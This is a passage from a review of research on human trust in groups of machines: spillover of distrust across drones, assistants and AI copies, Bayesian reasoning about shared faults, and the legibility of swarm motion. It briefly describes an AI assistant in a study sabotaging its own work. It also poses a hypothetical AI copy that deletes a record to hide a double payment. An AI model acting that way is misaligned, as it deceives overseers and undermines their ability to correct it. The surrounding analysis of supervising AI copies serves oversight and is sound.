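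*System-Wide Trust* (2022), which repeats and extends the airline scenario, points out that few if any earlier experiments had considered where users think a system begins and ends. It therefore measured how people perceived the similarity and functional relatedness of six crew members and six automated components. These perceptions matter because a passenger who thinks of the system as the airline can react very differently from one who thinks of it as the mask mechanism, without either reasoning badly.

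### Telling the members apart

If distrust spreads from one machine to others because they seem alike, making them look different might stop it. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this with four drones. Half the participants had similar drones, while the other half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups. People presumably noticed the differences but still thought of the drones as the same kind of machine.

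Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The lights in all four rooms worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Then, for 48 rounds, the living room's lights worked only 60% of the time. After each stage, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

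| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 45–46 | 63–68 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 44–46 | 41–42 (kitchen 43) |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms changed too, rising by about 20 points. The researchers take this change as a sign of system-wide trust, but a pull-down would have lowered trust in those rooms. Because those rooms never made a mistake, the students who heard one voice ended up with better-calibrated trust than those who heard four.

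Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer their own, because trust in the good rooms changed even though only the bad room's reliability had changed. But the good rooms' track records had also grown longer. Students used each room's automation in only about a third of the rounds, so they had tried it about four times by the first questionnaire. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often they used the automation. The experiment therefore shows that voices affect how people compare components, but it does not show that giving each machine a personality improves judgement.

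An average can also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chung and Yang in which people judged one artificial teammate in the presence of another. Some people let one teammate's record shift their view of the other in the same direction, some judged the two separately, and some contrasted them, so that a bad teammate made a good one look better. The first pattern was more common than the third. Whether people have system-wide trust may therefore vary from person to person, even for one task and one pair of machines.

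### When part of a swarm breaks

The members of a swarm are harder to tell apart than gauges or rooms because they are usually identical and there may be hundreds of them. The supervisor also generally depends on what they do together. Broken members could therefore lower trust in a swarm that still works.

In the first experiment on this, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues showed people recordings of swarms searching for targets after some of the robots had broken down (*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, 2021). People were more willing to rely on swarms with 5% or 15% of their robots degraded than on those with 20% or 50%, even though the swarms with the most degraded robots happened to collect the most targets. Either people cared about something other than the number of targets collected, or seeing broken robots affected their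 judgment more than that number did.

*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports a further online experiment in which each participant judged swarms with different proportions of degraded robots. This time the researchers controlled for the number of targets the swarm collected. People still said they would rely less on more degraded swarms. They also thought these swarms were worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles, searching efficiently and collecting targets.

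Capiola and colleagues interpret this as support for system-wide trust theory. The finding shows that people respond to the condition of a swarm's members as well as to its results. It differs slightly from the gauge finding, where a bad aid lowered trust in a good one, because people here judged the whole swarm, including its broken robots.

That judgement could be sensible. Suppose two swarms of 256 robots have each found 30 targets, but half the robots in one swarm have stopped working. A supervisor planning a long mission should prefer the intact swarm, because the damaged one can't lose as many more robots. It is harder to justify thinking that the damaged swarm has found fewer targets. Capiola and colleagues recommend a display that shows both the swarm's health and its results, which would help supervisors keep these two judgements separate.

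People behaved less predictably when they could help steer the swarm. Hamdan and colleagues had 23 people work with a simulated swarm of 256 robots on a three-minute search. After one minute, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once, and they earned ten cents for each target it collected. On a five-point scale, average ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness fell from 3.67 with 5% of the robots degraded to 3.09 with 50%, but neither this drop nor the change in people's willingness to rely on the swarm was statistically significant.

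The researchers say the study was too small because the pandemic cut it short. Participants' commands also sent each swarm on a different course, which made the trials hard to compare. The averages mostly lean the same way as in the other two experiments, so this result hardly counts against them. More worryingly, the ratings had almost no relation to how quickly people stepped in to change the heading, so lower trust in a damaged swarm may not lead a supervisor to act any sooner.

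This also depends on people noticing the damage. Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, found that people are poor at telling when and how much a flock has degraded. A supervisor who judges a swarm by how tidy it looks may distrust a healthy one or trust a damaged one.

### What thirteen fighter pilots can show

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers with little at stake. Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether professionals would behave the same way, and asked in their paper's title whether the pull-down effect is overstated. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that they put 13 experienced fighter pilots, active and retired, in command of four uncrewed aircraft in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots had to watch the aircraft for errors, report any odd behaviour and choose one to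 strike a ground target.

In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper had each pilot fly six scenarios with four aircraft. In two scenarios, all four aircraft flew without error. In the other four, one aircraft lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot hadn't reported the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. Afterwards the pilots rated their trust in the aircraft and how much mental effort each had demanded. The researchers also varied whether the aircraft all had the same name or were split into two "Snakes" and two "Lions".

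The faulty aircraft took more effort to deal with, but it did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. The names made no significant difference either. Lyons told Dolan that the team had found no evidence of contamination from one machine to others, but he called the sample "pretty small" and said that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

With only 13 pilots, the result is decent evidence against a very large drop in ratings among pilots like these, but weak evidence against a modest one. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty aircraft would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. Having each pilot fly several scenarios makes the ratings steadier and improves these odds somewhat.

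The study also can't show that expertise protected the pilots, because no novices flew the same scenarios. Several other things could explain the result:

- The error was mild and the aircraft fixed it, whereas the faulty aids in the gauge experiments went on being wrong.
- The controller made sure that every pilot knew which aircraft had erred.
- The pilots had to pick one aircraft for the strike, which is a good reason to keep four separate records.

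Lopez and colleagues raise the possibility that people start with a single opinion of the system and judge its parts separately as they get to know them. Only three of the experiments they review lasted several days, and all three found some component-specific trust. This explanation would fit the pilots, who have spent years learning which parts of an aircraft to worry about, but nobody has tested it directly.

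The pilots' skill also may not carry over to a swarm. A pilot can follow four named aircraft individually, but a supervisor of 256 robots can't track each robot's record or pick out the one that lagged.

### From one AI to AIs in general

People may generalise well beyond the AI systems in front of them. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI's immoral act changes people's moral opinion of other AIs, an effect they call moral spillover. In the first of two online experiments, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts colleagues' work and gets them scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and continues working. Participants then judged the assistant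 and assistants of its kind.

In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the 684 participants answered questions about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. Participants in both experiments rated from 1 to 7 how likely the group was to act immorally.

| Group that people judged | After a neutral act | After an immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
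| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues found that one assistant's bad behaviour made people judge other assistants more harshly, with no significant difference between human and AI assistants. When people judged a wider group, the behaviour counted against AIs but not against humans. After reading about the bad AI assistant, people also thought AIs in general were less likely to act well and less deserving of moral concern. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike because they are outsiders, but see humans as varied.

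The researchers conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans. Opinion of AIs did shift more after the immoral act, but people still thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). Everyone has met thousands of people and knows that some of them would sabotage a computer, so one more case adds almost nothing. The researchers speculate that people don't yet have enough experience of AIs to hold stable moral opinions of them. If so, one example could reasonably change their minds more. The second experiment changed three things at once (the name, the breadth of the group and having everyone rate both humans and AIs), so it doesn't show which of them stopped the spillover among humans.

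Moral opinion also differs from trust, since someone can think a chatbot capable of bad behaviour and still depend on it to add up a column of figures. Manoli and colleagues cite research by Longoni and others that comes closer to trust. Its 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, looked at mistakes in running government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of other people.

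If people generalise from one assistant to all AIs, they will very probably also generalise to copies of the same model. Generalising to copies is better justified, because they come from the same training, while AIs in general come from different companies and do different things. Blaming other copies of Ezal for its behaviour might therefore be good reasoning, even though blaming every AI seems unfair to most of them.

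### The argument for distrusting every copy

Suppose a company runs fifty copies of a model to process invoices, and one copy pays a supplier twice. The argument that the supervisor should now trust every copy less has four premises, each open to an objection.

1. *Something lasting in the copy caused the failure.* It may instead have been a fluke. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a copy that fails a task may succeed at the same task a minute later. This objection works only if such flukes are rare, because a model that pays one invoice in five twice has a lasting weakness, however randomly it strikes.
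2. *The other copies share the cause.* All fifty have the same training, but each may have different instructions, files, tools and messages from other copies. If one copy paid twice because someone had entered the invoice twice in its file, the others are no worse than before. On the other hand, a misleading note in a file that they all read would affect them all, and there is evidence that even different models often make the same errors.
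3. *The other copies will meet the conditions that set it off.* If the fault appears only with invoices in two currencies, copies that handle domestic suppliers may never show it. But the supervisor often doesn't know what the conditions were, and can't safely assume that they are unusual.
4. *The supervisor's trust did not already allow for it.* If long experience shows that the model pays 2% of invoices twice, another double payment is what the supervisor should expect. It is different if the copy did something new, such as paying the supplier and then deleting the record, because a known error rate for double payments doesn't cover that.

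The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. A supervisor who thinks it only fairly likely that the copies share a fault should still lower their trust in them, though by less than someone who is sure of it.

### How much one failure should count

Probability theory can be used to calculate the size of the change. In a simple example, there is a 10% chance that all members of a group share a fault. Each member fails half the time if they have the fault and 2% of the time if they don't. In either case, the members fail independently of one another.

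Before the supervisor has seen anything, the chance that a given member fails is

*0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068*, or about 7%.

Then one member fails. Failures are far more common with the fault than without it, so the fault is now much more likely. By Bayes' rule, its probability is the share of all failures that come from faulty groups:

*0.05 ÷ 0.068 = 0.735*.

The chance that another member fails is therefore

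*0.735 × 0.5 + 0.265 × 0.02 = 0.373*, or about 37%.

After a single failure, the supervisor's estimate of every other member's chance of failing is more than five times as high. If each member instead had an independent 0.1 chance of the fault, the estimate for each would still start at about 7%, but it would stay there after another member failed, because one member's failure would be no evidence about another's faults.

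| What the supervisor has seen | Chance that another member fails, shared fault | Chance that another member fails, separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% | 7% |
| One member fails | 37% | 7% |
| Two members fail | 49% | 7% |
| One fails, then three others succeed | 15% | 7% |
| One fails, then five others succeed | 6% | 7% |

Distrust that was reasonable after the first failure should therefore fade as other members succeed. In this example, five successes bring the estimate slightly below where it began. Even if participants in the gauge experiments had reason to suspect a common cause at first, their suspicion should have faded as the perfect aids continued to be right.

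The supervisor may not know whether the members share faults. If the two possibilities seem equally likely, the chance that another member fails after one failure is about 22%, halfway between 37% and 7%. The first failure was equally likely either way, so it doesn't help the supervisor decide between them, but the result of testing a second member does.

Shared faults matter even more for trust in the whole group. Suppose a group has ten members, each with a 7% chance of failing, and the job fails if at least five of them do. The job is more than 200 times as likely to fail with a shared fault (about 6%) as with separate faults (about 0.03%). A supervisor who looked only at individual reliability would see no difference between the two cases.

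The numbers are invented, and real faults are rarely so simple. The example also assumes that every member faces the same test. If one copy fails because an invoice is in two currencies, fifty successes on ordinary invoices are little evidence that the other copies lack the fault. To find out whether they share it, the supervisor should give them the same invoice.

### When to judge the group as one

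System-wide trust is a mistake when one member's failure has a cause that the others don't share, or when the others have already done well under the conditions that produced it. A cracked propeller on one drone is no reason to ground the other nine. An operator who has had time to see that three gauges are accurate shouldn't ignore them because a fourth is wrong. A supervisor who makes this mistake stops using machines that work or spends time checking them.

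Losing trust in a whole swarm because some of its members failed is reasonable when the cause is common to all of them. Hamdan and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary the reason a swarm degrades, for instance by telling some participants that an enemy has corrupted its algorithms and others that rough terrain has damaged some robots. This would test people's judgement much better than another experiment in which machines fail for no stated reason. If an enemy corrupted the algorithm that every robot runs, people should lose trust in all of them, but if terrain caused the damage, they should lose trust only in the robots that crossed it. Anyone who reacted the same way to both explanations would therefore be misjudging at least one of them.

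When members depend on each other, an operator may have reason to stop relying on some that they still trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one becomes unreliable, the operator may do best to stop using them all. The operator can still trust the others, which are working perfectly, as much as before.

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the weakest component limits trust in the whole system. The exception is an action that needs only some of the members, for which it is enough to trust those members. This exception covers much of what swarms are used for. If ten drones search a hillside and any nine could cover it, the weakest drone hardly limits the search, provided that the others notice the gap and fill it. A faulty drone does more harm if it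 sends its neighbours the wrong way, because its error then affects drones that are working properly.

For copies of one AI model, the supervisor should start by suspecting a shared cause. The copies have the same training, and often the same instructions, so a failure in one is more likely to recur in the others than a cracked propeller is to recur in other drones. The suspicion should weaken if the fault is found in one copy's file or tools, or if other copies handle the same task correctly. Until then, the supervisor can reasonably stop all the copies from doing the kind of work that failed. Pausing all their work would make sense only if the failure suggested a more general fault, such as a willingness to hide mistakes.

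## Whether people can read what a swarm is doing

A supervisor who may have to stop a swarm needs to see early on what it is doing. This can be hard even with one robot. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two mugs that stand close together at the far end of a table. If it takes the shortest path to the right-hand mug, a straight line, then for most of the way it is heading almost as directly for the left-hand one. The movement looks ordinary to someone who already knows which mug the robot will pick up, but anyone else can't tell which it will be until the hand has nearly arrived.

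In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a goal from the behaviour so far. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. If a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two mugs, a straight reach is predictable but not legible. Swinging the hand out to the right first, away from the left-hand mug, makes the movement less predictable and more legible.

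*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual scrawl, as a friend would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read their writing.

### Putting a number on legibility

Dragan and Srinivasa's model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. At each moment, the observer compares the robot's path so far with the most efficient route to each possible goal. If the path is a long detour to the left-hand mug but almost direct to the right-hand one, the right-hand mug is the more probable goal.

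The legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts *T* seconds. Each moment *t* counts in proportion to the time still left:

*legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt*

A score near 1 means the observer was nearly sure of the right goal almost from the start. The table applies the formula to a five-second reach, using made-up probabilities at four moments instead of a continuous curve.

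| Seconds elapsed | Weight | Probability of true goal, straight reach | Probability of true goal, reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The order of the probabilities affects the score because they are weighted. If the straight reach's four probabilities had come in reverse, starting at 0.8, it would have scored 0.65.

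Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a scale that combined speed and accuracy, they averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

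Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path was the better match for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. Five more people were asked how they thought the robot would reach, and they gave five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Predictability therefore depends on what the observer believes the machine can do, which a designer can't learn from the path.

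Exaggeration also stops helping after a point. In a test with 297 people and seven versions of the dot's path, moderate curves were much more legible than the straight line, but more exaggerated curves brought no further improvement. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object. The formula doesn't account for this because it includes only the goals on its list.

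Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten ways of scoring a robot arm's movements with people's guesses, and found that legibility also varied with the viewing angle and with how much of the movement people had seen. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on, and that may be more useful to them than knowing its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) treats passing side and destination as separate kinds of legibility.

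### A goal that belongs to the group

A swarm may have a goal that no single member's path reveals. For example, ten drones might be searching a hillside from south to north when one turns west to fill a gap left by a neighbour. An observer watching only that drone would quickly and confidently conclude that it was going west, but would be wrong about the direction of the search.

Watching the centre of the swarm instead doesn't always help. If half the drones head for one village and half for another, the centre moves towards the empty land between them. If the drones spread out evenly in every direction, the centre doesn't move.

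People seem inclined to watch a swarm as a whole. According to Mobility Engineering's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, people tend to perceive more than three or four objects as a group. They can quickly estimate the group's average motion, size and orientation, and they locate its centre accurately. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues propose that the state of the collective is the basic thing people perceive in a swarm. If so, people should be good at telling where a compact swarm is going and worse at judging anything that depends on how its members are arranged.

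In *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024) define a legible group as one that lets people understand both its spatial goal (the overall direction it is moving in) and its coordination objective (how the robots are moving in relation to one another). This definition makes legibility testable. The spatial goal and coordination objective are both facts about how the group is controlled, unlike the moods and characters that people also read into such motion.

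### Where the robots are going and what they are doing

Earlier experiments had looked only at the spatial goal. *Understanding Multi-Robot Systems* varied the group's trajectory, its dispersion (how spread out the robots are) and its stiffness (a setting that controls how the robots hold together). All three affected how well people could read the goal, and a straight path worked best. In *Communication Through Motion*, Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini found similar results with several groups moving at once.

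In the 2024 experiment, 21 engineering students and researchers put on virtual reality headsets and stood in a space about the size of a tennis court. In front of them were five glowing cubes. A group of five or fifteen robots took 60 seconds to travel to one of the middle three, following one of these rules:

- Under consensus, each robot moves towards the average position of its neighbours, so the group bunches together.
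- Under formation control, each robot keeps set distances from particular neighbours, so the group makes a shape.
- Under coverage control, each robot looks after the ground nearest to it, and the group gathers more densely where the ground matters more.

Participants first had to pick the right cube as soon as they felt sure. They were correct in 166 of 168 trials. With coverage control, they took about 14 seconds on average, less than a quarter of the journey.

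They then watched an example of each rule and had to name both the cube and the rule in new trials. They still got the cube right 123 times out of 126, but the rule only 86 times (68%). Guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

| | Trials | Rule named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 42 | 37 (88%) |
| Coverage | 42 | 28 (67%) |
| Formation | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Groups of five | 63 | 36 (57%) |
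| Groups of fifteen | 63 | 50 (79%) |

People did badly with formations. A pentagon of robots is obvious from above, but from eye height it looks like robots scattered across a floor. The shape also took time to appear, especially with five robots, and participants had been told to answer quickly. Larger groups were easier to read because fifteen robots fill out a pattern more completely than five. This fits the idea that people perceive a swarm as a whole.

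The participants misjudged which rule was hardest for them to recognise. About 71% named coverage, although they made more mistakes with formations.

The near-perfect results for the cubes may not hold in other settings. Participants knew the possible goals, saw one group at a time on an empty floor, and had nothing else to do. A supervisor watching drones over a forest has no marked goals to choose from. The layout also favoured straight paths. Every cube that the robots visited had another on each side, so swinging away from one neighbour would have meant swinging towards the other. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, too, the straight path is the most legible one for a goal in the middle. If there had been only two goals, close together like the mugs, a straight path might have done worse.

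Capelli and colleagues also programmed a version of coverage control in which the important area moves. They dropped it from the second part of their study because, in early tests, the robots looked too much like robots under consensus. The two programs would behave differently if the important area suddenly grew, but until then nobody could reliably tell them apart by watching. A supervisor can therefore read a swarm's current movement correctly and still not know what it will do when conditions change.

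In *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion through Trajectory, Collective Behavior*, Kim and Follmer (2021) compared three ways for a swarm to signal its goal: its path, its members' collective behaviour and how densely they are packed. They used online evaluations to measure legibility and what they call glanceability, which is how well an observer can predict the goal before consciously attending to the robots. Collective behaviour gave the best legibility overall, while the path gave the best glanceability.

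Capelli and colleagues report that the most legible behaviour in Kim and Follmer's study was rendezvous, another name for consensus. Bunching was therefore easy to read in both studies, although one showed people the robots from above on an ordinary screen and the other put people on the floor among them. These results don't show that swarms should generally bunch together. Thirty drones in a tight clump are easy to read but can search very little ground, so a designer may have to give up some efficiency for legibility, as with the arm that takes a detour to the mug. A supervisor who also has to answer a radio may benefit more from a swarm whose path is clear at a glance than from a more efficient one.

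### Eight hundred dots or four boxes

Supervisors of a distant swarm see only what their screen shows, and its designer has to choose whether to draw every member or one symbol for the whole group. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. Each participant supervised four simulated swarms of 200 drones, which chose new bases the way honeybees choose a nest site. Scouts assessed possible sites, returned to the hub and recruited other drones until one site had enough support. The supervisor could add support for a site, tell a swarm to abandon a site, or order a move to a site once 30% of the swarm supported it.

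Half of the 56 participants saw all 800 drones as coloured dots. The others saw each swarm as a box with four sections, one each for drones that were undecided, in favour of a site, committed to it or on the move. A section grew brighter as more drones were in that state. About once a minute, the experimenters asked a question, such as which swarms were investigating a certain site or whether support for it would fall.

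| | Every drone shown | One box per swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what was visible now | 59% | 92% |
| Correct answers about what it meant | 72% | 88% |
| Correct answers about what would happen next | 65% | 90% |
| Correct answers overall | 65% | 90% |
| Average value of the sites chosen, out of 100 | 90.3 | 92.1 |

The improvement in understanding is large and appears in all three kinds of question. However, the data come from separate evaluations at two universities, so differences in participants and procedure may explain part of the gap. The questions also suited the boxes because they were all about swarms and sites. Participants never had to identify a stalled drone, which a box can't show. People are already poor at noticing when part of a swarm has broken down, and a display that hides the members could make this worse.

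Better understanding did not lead to significantly better choices of site, probably because the swarms chose well on their own and left a well-informed supervisor little to improve. Both groups averaged above 90. Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the boxes led to better performance overall.

People who used the boxes reported significantly more mental demand, although their overall workload and frustration were lower on average. They also kept more pop-up information windows open, which the researchers take as a sign that the boxes didn't show enough information.

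In the earlier studies that Roundtree and colleagues review, which type of display worked better depended on the job. Group displays did worse when people had to guide a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. They did as well or better when people had to recognise the structure of a biological group, or when the connection to the swarm was unreliable. This is roughly what one would expect, since a hazard affects particular members and an outline of the group can leave those members out.

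Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues built a tablet display for this kind of job (*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, 2025). It showed each of 20 simulated robots, with trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. The 31 participants marked hazards for the robots to avoid and freed trapped robots by swiping near them. They kept more than half the robots working in nearly 94% of tasks and got more than half to the target in nearly 67%. A supervisor has to know where a trapped robot is to free it, but the study didn't compare this display with one that showed only the group, so we can't tell whether showing every robot caused these results.

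A sensible compromise would be to show the group as one symbol and draw individual members only when they behave differently from their neighbours. Supervisors would get the summary that helped in Roundtree and colleagues' comparison and could still see a stalled drone.

### Leaving a swarm alone while it settles

Neglecting a machine usually makes it perform worse, but a short period of neglect can help a swarm because its members need time to respond to one another after a command. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, which Roundtree and colleagues describe as the time allowed for a collective to stabilise before the operator gives new commands.

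Two drones are enough to show why. They are on different headings, and each turns towards the other's heading at a rate of a quarter of the difference per second. Together they close the gap at a rate of half its current size per second. They turn more slowly as the gap narrows, so the share of the original disagreement left after *t* seconds is

*disagreement = e^(−0.5t)*

To find when it falls to 5%, set e^(−0.5t) equal to 0.05. Then *t* = ln 20 ÷ 0.5, which is about six seconds.

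Suppose a larger flock settles at the same rate after a command to turn. Two seconds later, 37% of the disagreement remains and the flock still looks ragged. The supervisor takes this for a failure and sends a correction. If the correction scatters the headings as much as the first command did, the flock has to start settling again.

| Seconds since first command | Left alone | One correction at 2 seconds | A correction every 2 seconds |
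|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 37%, then 100% | 37%, then 100% |
| 4 | 14% | 37% | 37%, then 100% |
| 6 | 5% | 14% | 37%, then 100% |
| 8 | 2% | 5% | 37%, then 100% |

One early correction delays the flock's agreement by two seconds. A supervisor who corrects it every two seconds always sees it at least 37% disordered and could easily conclude that it doesn't work, even though it would be fine if left alone. Nam and colleagues found that people trusted a swarm more when its headings were better aligned, so this supervisor would probably also trust the flock less and feel more need to intervene.

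A ragged flock won't always sort itself out. In a flock with a fault, disagreement might fall normally to 40% and then stay there. After two seconds, this flock would look almost the same as a healthy one. After four, disagreement would be down to 14% in the healthy flock but still at 40% in the faulty one. The supervisor needs to know whether disagreement is still falling, which a single glance can't show. A display could help by plotting the flock's actual disagreement next to the curve that a healthy flock would follow.

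Roundtree and colleagues describe experiments in which displays did help with timing. In one, communication delays made a swarm harder to control, but operators who could see where each robot would be 20 seconds later did as well as operators with no delay. In another, people got close to the swarm's best possible performance sooner with a display designed around how the eye groups objects than with one that showed individual positions.

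The right wait depends on the swarm, so six seconds is only an example. If agreement spreads at half the speed, settling to 5% takes twelve seconds. Agreement tends to spread more slowly in a large flock where each drone responds to only a few neighbours, because a change has to pass through many drones. The supervisor may also not have six seconds. A flock flying at ten metres a second reaches a cliff 40 metres ahead in four seconds. Waiting makes sense for a correction meant to tidy up the flock, but not for an emergency stop.

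The time a swarm takes to settle into formation also affects how easily people can read it. In Capelli and colleagues' experiment, formations were hardest to recognise with five robots, whose shape took time to emerge even though the researchers had chosen starting positions to speed this up. A swarm is likely to be least legible just after it receives a new command, when an anxious supervisor is watching it most closely.

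### A clear path to the wrong field

Wallkotter and colleagues write that legibility makes a robot more transparent, which often increases people's trust in it. But a swarm can be perfectly legible and still not deserve trust.

Thirty crop-spraying drones that have been given the wrong map might fly in a tight group straight towards a neighbour's organic orchard. Within seconds, everyone on the ground would see where they were going. The drones would score close to 1 on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, because its "true goal" is whatever goal the machines are actually pursuing, good or bad. Yet they would be untrustworthy for this job, and the clearer their goal became, the less willing the farmer should be to depend on them.

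Legibility gives the farmer time. If the flight takes 60 seconds and the goal is clear after 10, the farmer has 50 seconds left to stop the drones. That time is very useful, but only to someone who has a stop button and knows that the orchard is organic. A flock that had the right map but wandered on its way to the right field would deserve more trust than the first, though the farmer would get less warning if something went wrong.

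In a worse case, the drones head for the right field and turn towards the orchard at the last moment. The farmer would feel sure of the goal for most of the flight and be wrong. The formula would give this path a low score, but the farmer can't calculate the score without already knowing the true goal. People's feeling that they have read a swarm is therefore weak evidence that they have read it correctly. The cloakroom experiment in Bristol leaves the same doubt, since the swarm's motion changed how predictable people thought it was. The doubt is greater with AI agents whose messages people can't read at all.

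Even when motion reveals a bad goal, people may not use the information. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials. Its movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, and participants could push it to another hole whenever they thought it was going wrong.

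Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when the robot needed correcting. With only ten people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The robot's competence did have an effect, but the opposite of what the researchers expected. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's errors and only 3% of the competent robot's. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot (10% against 2%). Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and step in as soon as it seems to go wrong, while they give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

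This seems to conflict with the finding by Hussein and colleagues that people rejected fewer wrong recommendations from a more reliable swarm. But the tasks were different, because anyone can see a red square heading for a blue hole, while an error in a swarm's recommendation may look just like a correct answer. A good record probably makes people less careful mainly when they have to look for mistakes. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the incompetent arm was on course to fail 48 times and the competent one only 16.

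Legibility may have helped so little because people corrected the arm late. When the arm moved in a legible or predictable way, people intervened on average only after it had completed between 84% and 96% of its path. By then even a straight reach has usually made its goal clear, so the early warning from a legible path had little chance to help.

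## Seeing purpose and character in a group of machines

Legibility concerns goals that machines have, but people also see goals in machines that have none. Perceived intent is the purpose an observer attributes to a machine or group, whether or not it has one.

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around near a square. Most viewers described a story about characters with intentions and desires. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of the research that followed, people see a fight when one triangle merely vibrates close to another. Knowing that triangles don't quarrel doesn't remove the impression, just as measuring the lines in a visual illusion doesn't dispel it.

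*Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reports that displays with two or more moving objects look more alive than displays with one. This makes sense because two objects can chase or avoid each other.

People can see a shared purpose in a group of shapes that share only a direction. In the Wolfpack effect, an illusion, dart-shaped figures drift at random while each keeps turning to point at a moving disc. They look like a pack hunting the disc, although their movement doesn't follow it. If they all point 90 degrees away from the disc, the impression disappears. Bai and Scholl (2024), in *Do visual objects lose their individuality*, showed people clips of about 1.5 seconds and asked how many darts they had seen. People reported fewer darts when the darts pointed at the disc than when they pointed away, even if they hadn't noticed where the darts were pointing. Bai and Scholl suggest that a shared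 goal makes people see the darts more as a group and less as individuals.

Making a group look more alive doesn't necessarily help people see what it is doing. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, Kawabe (2025) found that the position of a shape's eyes could make the shape seem more alive without helping people detect that it was chasing something.

### What makes many machines look like one

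A group looks more like a single thing, a quality called entitativity, when its members look alike, move alike and stay close together. A marching platoon shows all three cues far more than shoppers in a mall do. Most swarms show them too, because their members are usually identical and follow rules like Reynolds's.

People also see a group as more of a unit when they think its members share a goal, as Bera, Shaik and colleagues (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Modeling of Group Entitativity in Virtual Environments*. This effect could reinforce itself if a flock that looks like a unit also seems to have a purpose, which then makes it look even more like a unit.

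Close-knit groups of people tend to make outsiders uneasy. Three experiments led by Marlena Fraune looked at how people react to groups of robots:

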